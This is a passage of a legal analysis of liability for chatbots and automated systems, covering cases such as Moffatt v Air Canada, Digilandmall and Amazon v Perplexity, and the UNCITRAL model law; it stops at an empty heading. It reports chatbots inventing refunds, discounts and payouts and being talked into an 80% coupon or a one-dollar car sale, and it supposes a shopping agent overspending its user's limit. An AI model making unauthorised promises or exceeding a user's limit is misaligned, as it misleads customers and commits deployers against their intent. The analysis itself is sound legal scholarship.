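# Court Rulings on Automated Systems as a Guide to How Deployed AI Should Behave

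## How a court ruling can act as a specification for an automated system

Businesses use automated systems such as vending machines, web shops, trading programs and chatbots to deal with customers. When such a system makes an error and someone loses money, a court may have to decide who bears the loss. The ruling is meant to settle that dispute, but other companies with similar systems can also use it as guidance on how their own systems should behave. A body of such rulings may come to serve some of the purposes of a design document.

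Suppose an online clothes shop runs a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether a sale coat can be returned, and the chatbot answers that the shop refunds sale items within 60 days. The shop does not refund sale items, and this policy is stated on another page of its site. The customer buys the coat for 200 dollars and tries to return it. The shop refuses, and the customer sues and wins. What should the shop now make the chatbot do?

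The court decided that the customer gets money but did not specify how the chatbot should behave, so the shop has several options. The chatbot could state the policy correctly, decline to discuss refunds and link to the policy page, or pass every refund question to an employee. The shop could also switch the chatbot off, or leave it alone and honour whatever it promises, if wrong promises are rare enough. The shop could add a warning that answers may be wrong, though whether the warning would protect it is a separate legal question.

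The shop in this example is the deployer, meaning the company or person that uses an automated system with customers or counterparties, whether or not it built the system. The developer is the company that builds or trains the underlying system. A small shop usually rents a language model from a developer, while a large technology company may be both developer and deployer.

A specification states how a system should behave, and people use it to train, configure or test that system. A prominent public example is the Model Spec from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, and as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the desired behaviour but not how engineers should produce it. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority so that a model can resolve conflicts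 between OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and users. It also includes short examples of borderline cases, which usually show an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

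A de facto specification is a standard that shapes a system's behaviour in practice without having been issued as a specification. A court ruling would count as one if deployers changed their systems to fit it. Its guidance would be more one-sided than the Model Spec's. When a customer wins, the ruling identifies one unacceptable answer and gives the judge's reasons, but there is no example of an acceptable answer unless another deployer has won a similar case.

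### Where a deployer can change behaviour

A shop that wants to act on a ruling has six main places to do it.

| Place | What it is | What the shop could do about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model itself on examples | Train the model on correct answers to refund questions |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message | Tell the model to quote the refund page and promise nothing beyond it |
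| Retrieved documents | Texts that the system looks up when it answers | Correct or delete an outdated returns page |
| Output filter | Software that checks or blocks an answer before the user sees it | Block answers that mention refunds and show a link instead |
| Spending limit | A cap on what the system can pay out or commit by itself | Let the chatbot grant refunds up to 50 dollars |
| Human approval | An employee's confirmation before an action takes effect | Send every larger refund to staff |

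A shop that rents its model can seldom retrain it, so it works mostly with the other five. The system prompt is the quickest to change, but the model may not follow it. A word filter is more dependable but cruder, because it would block the correct answer that sale items can't be refunded along with the false one. Spending limits and human approval of payments would stop the chatbot from paying a refund but not from promising one, which is what caused the harm in the coat case.

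Courts see the combined result of all these layers. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A judge may know nothing about these layers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about a chatbot's wrong answer on refunds, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable even though the airline had given no information about what kind of chatbot it ran.

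### The legal terms

A contract is an agreement that courts enforce, so if the chatbot's promise became part of the sale contract, the shop must keep it and the customer can return the coat for 200 dollars. This depends on attribution, which means treating an automated system's acts or statements as those of a legal person.

Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The tort closest to the coat case is negligent misrepresentation, which is a false statement made without reasonable care that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it, meaning they act on it because they believe it. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money that compensates for the loss. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, damages should put the claimant where they would have been without the misrepresentation, which generally means awarding the price paid minus the market value at the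 time of sale. If the customer paid 200 dollars for a coat worth 150, they keep the coat and receive 50.

Unfair-competition law forbids misleading commercial practices, and in Germany a consumer association can sue under it even if no customer has lost money. The remedy is then an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, usually backed by a penalty. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, describes such a suit before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm over false statements by a medical practice's chatbot. The court ordered the medical practice to stop the false statements, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach.

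The same wrong sentence about the coat can therefore have different consequences, and avoiding each requires different behaviour. Under contract law, the shop avoids liability if the chatbot promises only what the shop will honour. In negligence, the shop avoids liability if it took reasonable care, even if the chatbot occasionally errs. Under an injunction, the chatbot must not produce the sentence again.

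A ruling's effect beyond its own parties depends on whether it is a binding precedent, which later courts must follow, or a persuasive one, which they may take into account. In common-law systems such as those of England and most of Canada, the decisions of higher courts bind the lower courts in the same jurisdiction. A small-claims decision is made at the lowest level, so it binds the parties but not other courts or later members of the same tribunal. In *Wadler v. The Owners, Strata Plan VR 495* (2021), a dispute about the running of an apartment building, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described the tribunal's previous decisions as "not binding but which I find persuasive". German courts have no general duty to follow earlier judgments, but in practice they give great weight to those of the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm judgment may still reach that court, since CMS listed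 it in June 2026 as not final, with an appeal allowed.

### Five premises

The claim that rulings work as a de facto specification for automated systems is a chain, and it holds only if every link does:

1. Rulings attach costs to behaviour.
2. Deployers learn of the rulings.
3. Lawyers or engineers can draw a general rule from them.
4. Deployers or developers can put that rule into the system.
5. The rule arrives while the system is still in use.

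Suppose a chatbot would give *n* wrong answers a year if nobody corrected it, a share *p* of them end in an award, the average award is *d*, and defending a claim costs *c* on average. A deployer that cares only about money will pay for a correction if it costs less per year than *n* × *p* × (*d* + *c*). Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 of it in damages and the rest in interest and tribunal fees. With 1,000 wrong answers a year and one in a hundred leading to an award of that size, the bill would be about 8,100 dollars before defence costs. That easily justifies rewriting a sentence in a prompt, but it would not cover the cost of an employee to check every answer. Bad publicity can add substantially to the bill. However, rulings would give deployers little financial reason to correct their systems if their bills stayed much the same either way, for instance because hardly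 any customers sue or because an insurer pays.

Companies that weren't party to a case depend on intermediaries to learn about it, and law firms spread the news quickly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) appeared within five weeks of the hearing in Hamm and covered both that case and the Canadian one for clients. Such bulletins are evidence that the news was sent, but they don't show whether shop owners received it. If interviews found that most deployers had never heard of the leading cases, or if deployers had changed their chatbots for unrelated reasons, such as a routine vendor update, that would be strong evidence against the idea that news of rulings leads deployers to change their chatbots.

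DLA Piper also drew the general rule that judges applying traditional standards of liability will not treat a chatbot's statements differently from static content. The rule is plausible, but it rests on two decisions, one of which binds no other court while the other is open to appeal. The orders themselves offer little help in finding general rules, because an order has to be precise enough to enforce. The tribunal in *Wadler* refused to order "regular" council meetings for that reason, and the Hamm order lists particular specialist titles that the practice must not give its directors. Anything more general has to come from the judge's reasons, which also cover matters unrelated to the system. For example, Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline had not filed the terms it relied on, and a chatbot's designer can learn nothing from that. If courts reached opposite results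 on similar facts, or if accidents of procedure decided most cases, there would be no rule to extract.

Even a clear rule may not translate into software. A system prompt can easily include "Do not promise refunds on sale items", but it can't capture "Take reasonable care that your statements are accurate", because care describes what the shop did beforehand, such as testing the chatbot and reviewing its documents, rather than any single answer. Other legal tests depend on what the customer believed and whether the belief was reasonable, and OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation. Writing a rule down does not guarantee the behaviour either. OpenAI says its own models depart from the Model Spec partly because training can lag behind the text and never covers every situation, and because models may generalise in unintended ways. For a given rule, this link fails if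 no affordable combination of the changes in the table gets the system to follow it.

A ruling may come too late to guide the system it concerns. The passenger in *Moffatt* consulted the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled fifteen months later, in February 2024. OpenAI, by comparison, usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee told the passenger that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which suggests that a complaint can prompt a correction sooner than a judgment can. The premise that a ruling can act as a specification is false if deployers have usually corrected or replaced the system by the time a court decides. Replacement alone should not count against the premise, though, because a late ruling still applies to a new model that has the same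 fault, such as inventing a refund policy.

### Law as an incentive and law as content

A court ruling can matter in two ways that are easily confused in discussions of AI and law. It can act as an incentive for the deployer, which faces liability and decides how to respond, or it can supply a rule that engineers build the system to follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between legal regulation, which places requirements on those who build and use AI, and legal alignment, which means designing the systems themselves to follow the law. Under this definition, a legally aligned system would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not the law of fraud applies to software. The paper treats law as a minimum, to which other standards of good behaviour can add.

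A ruling can act as an incentive without acting as a specification, and the reverse is also possible. A shop that switches off its chatbot after losing in court has responded to the incentive, but no system follows the rule as a result. The cost of losing can even encourage the wrong change. The passenger in *Moffatt* had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A shop that wanted only to lose fewer cases could make its chats harder to save without correcting the false answers.

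A ruling can also supply content for a specification without giving the developer an incentive to follow it. A developer could add the facts of *Moffatt* to its training examples, even though the decision binds no other court and nobody would fine the developer for ignoring it. The cost premise is then irrelevant, and most of the worry about precedent no longer applies. The ruling's value as a specification depends instead on whether the tribunal's reasoning is good advice for a chatbot.

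So far, written specifications mostly refer to the law in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec has hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, and one of them is to avoid behaviour that would violate laws. Kolt and colleagues also point to output filters whose hazard categories include defamation and intellectual property, and to usage policies that prohibit unlawful uses. None of these settles what the shop's chatbot should answer when its documents disagree about the coat, but a judgment on such a case would at least address that question.

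## When a machine's offer or promise binds the company that runs it

A drinks machine can sell a can while its owner is asleep, and the sale is as valid as one over a counter. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration (something each side gives in exchange). It doesn't need both sides to know about the deal when it forms, because courts look at how each side's conduct appears to the other. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) starts from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, which defines an offer as a show of willingness to make a deal that justifies another person in thinking that their agreement will conclude it. The owner of the drinks machine showed that willingness by stocking it and switching it on.

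It is harder to say whether the same reasoning covers a machine that offers something its owner never chose to sell.

### Three cases from before chatbots

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove to an automatic car park in London. At the entrance, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. An accident there later injured him severely, and the trial judge put half the blame on the company. The company pointed to small print on the ticket, which referred to conditions displayed inside the building. One condition excluded liability for injuries to customers.

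In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the England and Wales Court of Appeal dismissed the car park company's appeal. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot or, in this case, by driving up to the light. In his view, the contract was complete before Thornton could read the ticket, so the ticket came too late to add terms. The other two judges left open exactly when the contract formed, although lawyers often cite Lord Denning's reasoning as the court's view of machine contracts. Lord Justice Megaw decided the case on the narrower ground that the company had not fairly drawn an unusual condition to the customer's attention in time.

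In *Thornton*, the company had written the price notice at the entrance, whereas no one at a shop writes the sentences its chatbot produces. The case explains why a company must keep to terms it chose in advance and can't add others afterwards, but not why terms that nobody chose should bind it.

*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, comes closer to that problem. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. He posted a cheque for the premium that morning and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when the payment had arrived. Without that information, State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m.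 that day, before the accident.

State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable product of a computer. The court rejected both arguments. Claims staff had known the facts for days before the company posted the reinstatement notice, and the court treated the whole company as knowing what any part of it knew. On the computer error, the court wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and found that employees could have prevented the error by entering the right information.

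The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests. It rests on waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right, and on the knowledge and mistakes of human staff, so it doesn't set a general rule that companies must honour their computers' errors. Bockhorst had also hidden nothing. If no employee had known about the accident, State Farm would have had a much better argument. For a company with a chatbot, the more useful lesson is that a court may treat one department as knowing what another knows. If the complaints team knows that the chatbot invents discounts, the court may decide that the sales team knows it too.

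An English dispute concerned tax on software that insurance brokers used to carry out transactions with insurers. According to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), a case note, the customs authority first ruled that the software could assess and accept risks on the insurers' behalf. In April 2004 it told the software company that its services were not exempt from value added tax, and the company went to the High Court a year later. English lawyers now cite the judgment as authority that software can conclude a binding contract without any employee reviewing it. The legal description of the software also mattered for tax, because the law exempts insurance intermediaries but generally not businesses that merely supply a tool.

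### Tool, messenger or agent

Lawyers have three main ways to describe a system that makes a deal for a company. Suppose the clothes shop's chatbot tells a customer that the 200-dollar coat is 30% off today. Nobody at the shop has approved the discount, but the customer orders the coat and expects to pay 140 dollars.

If the chatbot is a tool, what it says counts as a statement by the shop. Helms and colleagues quote a companion summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which calls computer programs "the instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The person using the program bears the consequences of a malfunction, even one that neither they nor the designer foresaw. The Restatement illustrates this with a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from a shop on account. When the dog starts making trips without being sent, the owner must still pay, because the shopkeeper had no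 notice that anything had changed. On this view, the customer gets the coat for 140 dollars unless something should have warned them that the discount was false.

A messenger carries someone else's statement, and legal systems differ on who bears the loss when the messenger garbles it. In *Henkel v Pape*, an English case from 1870, a telegraph clerk's mistake turned an order for three rifles into one for fifty, and the court held the buyer only to three. German law lets the sender cancel a wrongly transmitted statement but makes the sender compensate someone who relied on it. Treating a chatbot as a messenger would fit a case where it reports the shop's real 10% discount as 30%, but not one where it invents a discount, because then there was no original message to garble.

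In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind the principal even without permission if the principal's own conduct led others reasonably to believe that the agent had it. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should apply this doctrine to customer-service chatbots, since the business chooses and monitors the system while customers can't tell which of its promises are authorised. Hinojosa rejects the objection that liability would discourage innovation, replying that innovation which works only by shifting costs to consumers doesn't deserve a subsidy. Helms and colleagues say a chatbot can't be an agent because it has no legal personality, but they think apparent authority applies by analogy.

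The difference matters when a chatbot makes an offer outside its stated role. Suppose a shop labels its chatbot "Track your parcel", and the chatbot offers 30% off a coat. On the plain tool theory, the shop made the offer. Under apparent authority, the customer has a weaker claim, because the shop presented the chatbot as a source of delivery news, and an agent's own assurances can't create authority. A chatbot labelled "Sales assistant" would probably bind the shop on either theory. A general-purpose chatbot has even less of an authorised role, and a court in Hangzhou refused to treat one's promise of compensation as its operator's.

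Apparent authority is the most useful of these theories for a designer because it depends on things the company controls, such as the label, the page where the chatbot appears and the tasks it visibly performs. It also explains why a court might enforce a 30% discount but not the one-dollar sale of a Chevrolet Tahoe that a car dealer's chatbot accepted after a customer told it to agree to everything. If no contract forms, an American court can still enforce a promise through promissory estoppel, which protects someone who acted on a promise when the promisor should have expected them to.

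### What the statutes settle

Legislators have removed most of the doubt about whether automated contracts are valid. They have said less about when a company can escape one.

Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, two parties' systems can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract with a system by taking steps that they are free to refuse and that they know, or have reason to know, will cause the system to complete the deal. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. Despite the phrase "electronic agents", the drafters' comments describe such systems as tools with no will of their own. The clothes shop therefore can't escape the coat sale merely because no employee read the chat. It could still argue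 that a customer had no reason to think a parcel-tracking chatbot could complete a sale, or that the discount was a mistake.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a draft that has no force until a country enacts it. The official text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, such as most chatbots.

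Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, for example in a trading platform's rules. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide explains this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests asking who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Here the answer to each question is the clothes shop, even if it rents the model from a developer. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution. Article 7 leaves liability to other law, and the shop keeps any claim it has against the developer.

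Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives a company a way to disown an unexpected action. The other party can't rely on the action if two conditions are met:

- the company could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The invented 30% discount would fail the second condition, because shops often sell coats at 30% off and the customer had no reason to be suspicious. It might also fail the first, because chatbots are now known to invent discounts, and each publicised case makes it harder for a company to call the next one unforeseeable.

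Article 8 is optional because some drafters feared that a special rule would interfere with national law on mistake. The drafters also dropped a proposal for a rule on how to establish the state of mind of a party that acts through a machine, a central problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about erroneous trades.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet, although the evidence is indirect. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September lists enactments of eleven model laws, the newest from 2022, but does not include this one. In a separate note from May, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) called countries' uptake of its electronic commerce texts "uneven" and reported plans to combine them into a single text. Canada, for example, has been slow to adopt them. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, every Canadian jurisdiction has had a version of UNCITRAL's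 1996 electronic commerce law since the early 2000s, but UNCITRAL has since produced four more model laws and a convention.

The Parliament of Mauritius legislated after 2024 but kept to the older rules. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) recognises contracts between a person and an automated system, or between two systems, but has no rule on attribution or unexpected actions. It presumes that a proposal a business makes to the online public at large is an invitation to make offers, unless the proposal clearly shows an intention to be bound. The customer's order is then the offer, which the business can refuse. The presumption doesn't cover proposals addressed to specific people, so a discount that a chatbot offers to one named customer could commit a shop more readily than the same discount on a web page.

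California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, limits the defences of a person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, which has a similar aim, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule only because it used an automated system. Neither provision makes a chatbot's promise a contract, so a Californian shop could still argue that a customer never believed the discount its chatbot offered was real.

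### An 80% discount and a 3,000-dollar payout

Two disputes that apparently never reached a court show how much depends on the customer's belief.

The first example comes from an anonymous Reddit post of February 2026, which Hinojosa retells, so the facts are uncertain. A customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than 8,000 pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The business refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

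There was probably no contract at the discounted price. The order, with its code in the comments, looks like an offer to buy at a fifth of the normal price, which the business then refused. The customer could argue that the deal was already complete in the chat, or that the business accepted the order by taking the deposit. Both arguments depend on what a reasonable customer would have believed. Haggling isn't dishonest, and a customer who asked once and received a working 10% code would have a good claim. But this customer had watched the chatbot give way repeatedly for an hour, and had then seen the checkout reject the code. By that point a reasonable person would at least have asked an employee. The second condition of Article 8 would very probably be met, and the business would only need to show that it could not reasonably have expected the discount.

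The second dispute involved Robert Brown, a homeowner in Utah with a faulty air conditioner and a contract with Choice Home Warranty. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a local news report, reproduces the key messages. Brown rejected a proposal that would have cost him 1,800 dollars and asked instead for the maximum payout of 3,000 dollars, saying he would buy and install a new unit himself. The chatbot accepted his request, promised to "proceed with the payout option" for that amount, and later told him the payment was on its way. When it didn't arrive, he telephoned, and an employee told him that the company had been running an AI system for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to people".

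Brown had much better reasons for his belief. He thought he was writing to a person, in the channel the company provided for claims. By his account, the contract allowed the company to pay cash instead of repairing or replacing the unit, so the company might well agree to his request. He also gave something in return by taking on the purchase and installation himself. Even under Article 8, the company would probably have had to pay, since nothing in the chat suggested a malfunction.

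The company eventually paid, after a KSL reporter contacted it. The director of Utah's consumer protection division told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices, but the division didn't investigate the case. The company was reacting to press attention, so its payment doesn't show what a court would have decided.

The comparison suggests that believable promises cost a deployer the most. A court would probably not hold a company to an absurd bargain, but a payout that fits the customer's contract and has been confirmed several times looks like any other settlement.

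### When a shopping agent overspends

With a shopping agent, the consumer's own software makes the commitment. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for at most $150, and it orders a pair for $400.

Article 7 would attribute the order to the shopper, who set the agent to work, pays for the shoes and receives them, even though the order came as a surprise. Article 8 would rarely help the shopper, because the seller sees only an ordinary order at the listed price and has no reason to suspect a limit. Apparent authority leads to the same result, since a private limit on an agent's powers doesn't bind a seller who doesn't know about it. The shopper would owe the seller 400 dollars and would have to seek compensation from the agent's provider. Consumer law can reduce the shopper's loss, for instance through the European Union's right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days.

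No court appears to have decided such a case. The nearest ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned access to a website. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. A federal district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the assistant had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

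The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, as 杨 explained in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots and the user's instructions to Perplexity's servers, which return directions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon. A court could rule differently on an agent that runs on its provider's servers and logs in from there.

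Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerns only the temporary ban, so Amazon's lawsuit can continue. The ruling supports the idea that an agent's acts belong to the person who gives the instructions. But it applies a hacking statute, which concerns who entered a computer system, so it doesn't decide whether that person must pay for an order they didn't want. Under contract law, that depends on what the seller could reasonably believe.

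The European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 would require the provider of a shopping agent to let consumers choose, on first use, which contracts they must confirm, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. They could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet certain criteria, such as exceeding a maximum price, or let the agent buy without confirmation. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. The rules would not cover financial services and would apply only 12 months after the final regulation enters into force.

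### What the rules imply for a system's behaviour

A deployer that wants to avoid unwanted contracts should limit what its system can promise as well as what it can pay. The British shop's checkout rejected the false coupon, but the chatbot had already promised the discount. A safer chatbot would take every discount from the shop's pricing system and test each code before showing it. If a customer asked for more, it could say that it can't change prices and offer to pass the request to an employee.

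The company should also explain the chatbot's limits before the customer relies on it. *Thornton* suggests that a warning in the order confirmation would come too late, and that an unusual term needs more prominence than an ordinary one. Helms and colleagues recommend an express statement that the chatbot can't bind the company. Hinojosa objects that standard disclaimers would defeat the reliance the law is meant to protect. A specific notice such as "This assistant cannot agree prices or refunds" is easier to defend than a general warning about errors, if it is true. If the chatbot negotiates payouts every day, the company's conduct contradicts the notice.

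The chatbot should ask an employee before making a large commitment. If the employee catches the mistakes, a check pays for itself when the share of commitments that are mistaken, multiplied by the loss from honouring a mistaken one, is greater than the cost of the check. If one commitment in 500 is mistaken and a check costs 4 dollars, the threshold is 2,000 dollars. An employee would then check Brown's 3,000-dollar payout but not the 60-dollar discount on the coat. The threshold should probably be lower in practice, because customers try harder to persuade a chatbot when more money is at stake, which makes mistakes more common among large commitments. Until the employee has answered, the chatbot should describe the payout as a request, not a decision.

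Customers also need a confirmation step that summarizes the item, quantity and total price before the final click. This step protects the business as well as the buyer, because the Mauritian Act lets a person withdraw an input error if the system gave them no chance to correct it, they report the error promptly and they have not benefited from the goods. Section 10 of UETA contains a similar rule.

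A shopping agent should treat its user's spending limit as fixed and stop when an order would exceed it. It could also send the limit to the seller with the order. A seller that received an order for $400 shoes marked "maximum $150" would have reason to know something had gone wrong, and under Article 8 it could lose the right to insist on payment.

When a mistake gets through, the company should correct it quickly. State Farm reinstated Bockhorst's policy, then waited more than five weeks to tell him he wasn't covered. Choice Home Warranty's chatbot kept confirming a payment that the company later refused to make. An employee who learns of a false promise should be able to stop the chatbot from repeating it and tell the customer the same day, before the customer spends money relying on it.

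## Orders placed at a mistaken price

A web shop's software will accept an order at a wrong price, which may leave the shop with a contract it never wanted. The shop's main defence is the law of unilateral mistake. Courts judge a deal by appearances, so they generally favour the buyer, unless the buyer knew that the seller did not mean the stated terms.

The leading example is *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939. The sellers of Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The trade priced skins by the piece, and both sides had done the same in their earlier talks. The court found that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, so there was no contract. It is harder to tell whether an online shopper has noticed such a mistake, and two Singapore courts had to decide whether six friends had done so when they ordered a large number of mispriced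 printers from a website.

### Six friends and 1,606 printers

On 8 January 2003, staff in Singapore were practising with a new template for changing many prices at once. One of them, Samuel Teo, uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site. The template contained made-up numbers, which the software copied to three websites. A Hewlett Packard laser printer that cost S$3,854 appeared under the name "55" for S$66. The seller, Digilandmall, did not notice for almost five days.

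The Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004) reconstructs what happened next from chat logs and emails. At 1.17 a.m. on 13 January, a friend who had just ordered three printers and thought someone had posted the wrong price messaged Chwee Kin Keong, a former banker. Chwee replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He wanted as many printers as he could get, and joked about suing if the seller refused to deliver. At about 2.05 a.m. he ordered 100.

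Chwee also alerted his friends, who alerted others. Mark Yeow, who ran a marketing business, ordered 760 printers for himself in four batches between 2.42 and 3.59 a.m. At about 3 a.m. he woke his brother, who asked for some too but let Yeow decide how many, so Yeow ordered another 330 for him. By 4.21 a.m. the six friends had ordered 1,606 printers between them. They expected to pay S$105,996 for goods worth about S$6.2 million.

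Their orders triggered automatic emails headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation from HP online". Digilandmall discovered the error only when a prospective customer called at about 9.15 a.m. to ask whether S$66 was correct. It removed the printer from the websites and told buyers the next day that it would not deliver. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, but only the six friends sued.

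Digilandmall first argued that there was no contract, because its emails said "call to enquire" under the heading "Availability". The High Court rejected this because the company had avoided the phrase "subject to stock availability" to attract orders, and had set no limit on quantities. The fact that a computer had sent the confirmations made no difference, since Digilandmall had programmed it. The company therefore had to rely on the pricing mistake as its defence.

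### How the courts inferred what the buyers knew

All six friends denied thinking that the price was wrong. They said they had seen a good deal and concentrated on the profit. The trial judge, V K Rajah, treated their own searches as evidence against them. Several had looked up the printer elsewhere and found that it sold for around US$2,000. They said they wanted to estimate their profit, but that required learning the true price, and anyone who had learned it would have seen that S$66 was a mistake.

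Other evidence supported the same conclusion. At 2.58 a.m. Chwee emailed 54 people to say that the price might be a mistake, that the seller might refuse to deliver, and that he hoped the offer would last until they read his message. Malcolm Tan, a lawyer, said he had thought the printer might be obsolete, and the judge asked what Tan would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the buyer with the best case was Ow Eng Hwee, who ran an internet business. He admitted that the product name "55" had struck him as "weird", but said he was reassured to find the same price on the seller's second website. He also telephoned the company later that day to check his orders. The court had "some slight reservation" about the finding that Ow knew of the mistake, but let it stand. He had known that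 the two websites were related, and he could have waited until morning to order.

Chwee's chat comes close to a confession. The price searches are weaker evidence because an honest bargain hunter also compares prices, though the quantities ordered and the haste made the searches look worse. Rajah accepted that a court might treat a buyer differently if they had bought a printer for their own use, so the case does not settle what would have happened to a customer who ordered only one.

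### Where the two courts disagreed

Both courts ruled for Digilandmall, but they disagreed about buyers who should have known of a mistake and did not. Rajah held that this constructive knowledge was enough to make a contract void, meaning it never existed. He also found that the six buyers had actual knowledge, so he did not need the wider rule to decide the case.

The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the contract is void only if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. Actual knowledge includes wilful blindness, where a person has a real reason to suspect a mistake and avoids finding out. A buyer with only constructive knowledge has a contract, but a court can set it aside under equity, the flexible rules that English judges developed to soften the strict law. The court can do this only if the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspicion.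 Rajah had doubted that equity should have any role here, because he feared it would make contracts less certain.

The appeal court's rule protects careless buyers more than Rajah's does. The judges reasoned that the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care, and that people cannot act unconscionably on facts they do not know. Someone who orders a S$66 printer without suspecting an error therefore keeps the deal, even if a more attentive shopper would have noticed the mistake. Under Rajah's rule, the same buyer would lose it. Canadian courts have tended towards Rajah's approach, though they base it on equity.

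The disagreement also affects people outside the contract. Suppose Yeow had received his printers and sold one to a student who knew nothing about the mistake. If Yeow's contract was void, he never owned the printer and the student could lose it. If the contract was valid until a court set it aside, the court could protect the student.

After the appeal, a Singapore court would ask four questions about an order at a mistaken price:

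1. *Was there a contract?* The court looks at what the seller's messages would mean to a reasonable buyer. If the seller had not yet accepted the order, it can simply refuse.
2. *Was the mistake about an important term?* A shop that lists a 200-dollar coat at 20 dollars by accident has made such a mistake. A shop that chooses 20 dollars because it misjudges demand has only made a bad bargain.
3. *Did the buyer know, or should the buyer have known?* If the buyer knew, there is no contract. If a reasonable buyer would have suspected nothing, the seller must deliver.
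4. *Was there sharp practice?* This matters when the buyer should have known but the court cannot find that they did. Rushing to order before the seller notices is the typical example.

The seller's own carelessness does not prevent it from relying on the mistake, although the appeal court would weigh it when applying equity.

### Sellers who escaped an unsuspecting buyer

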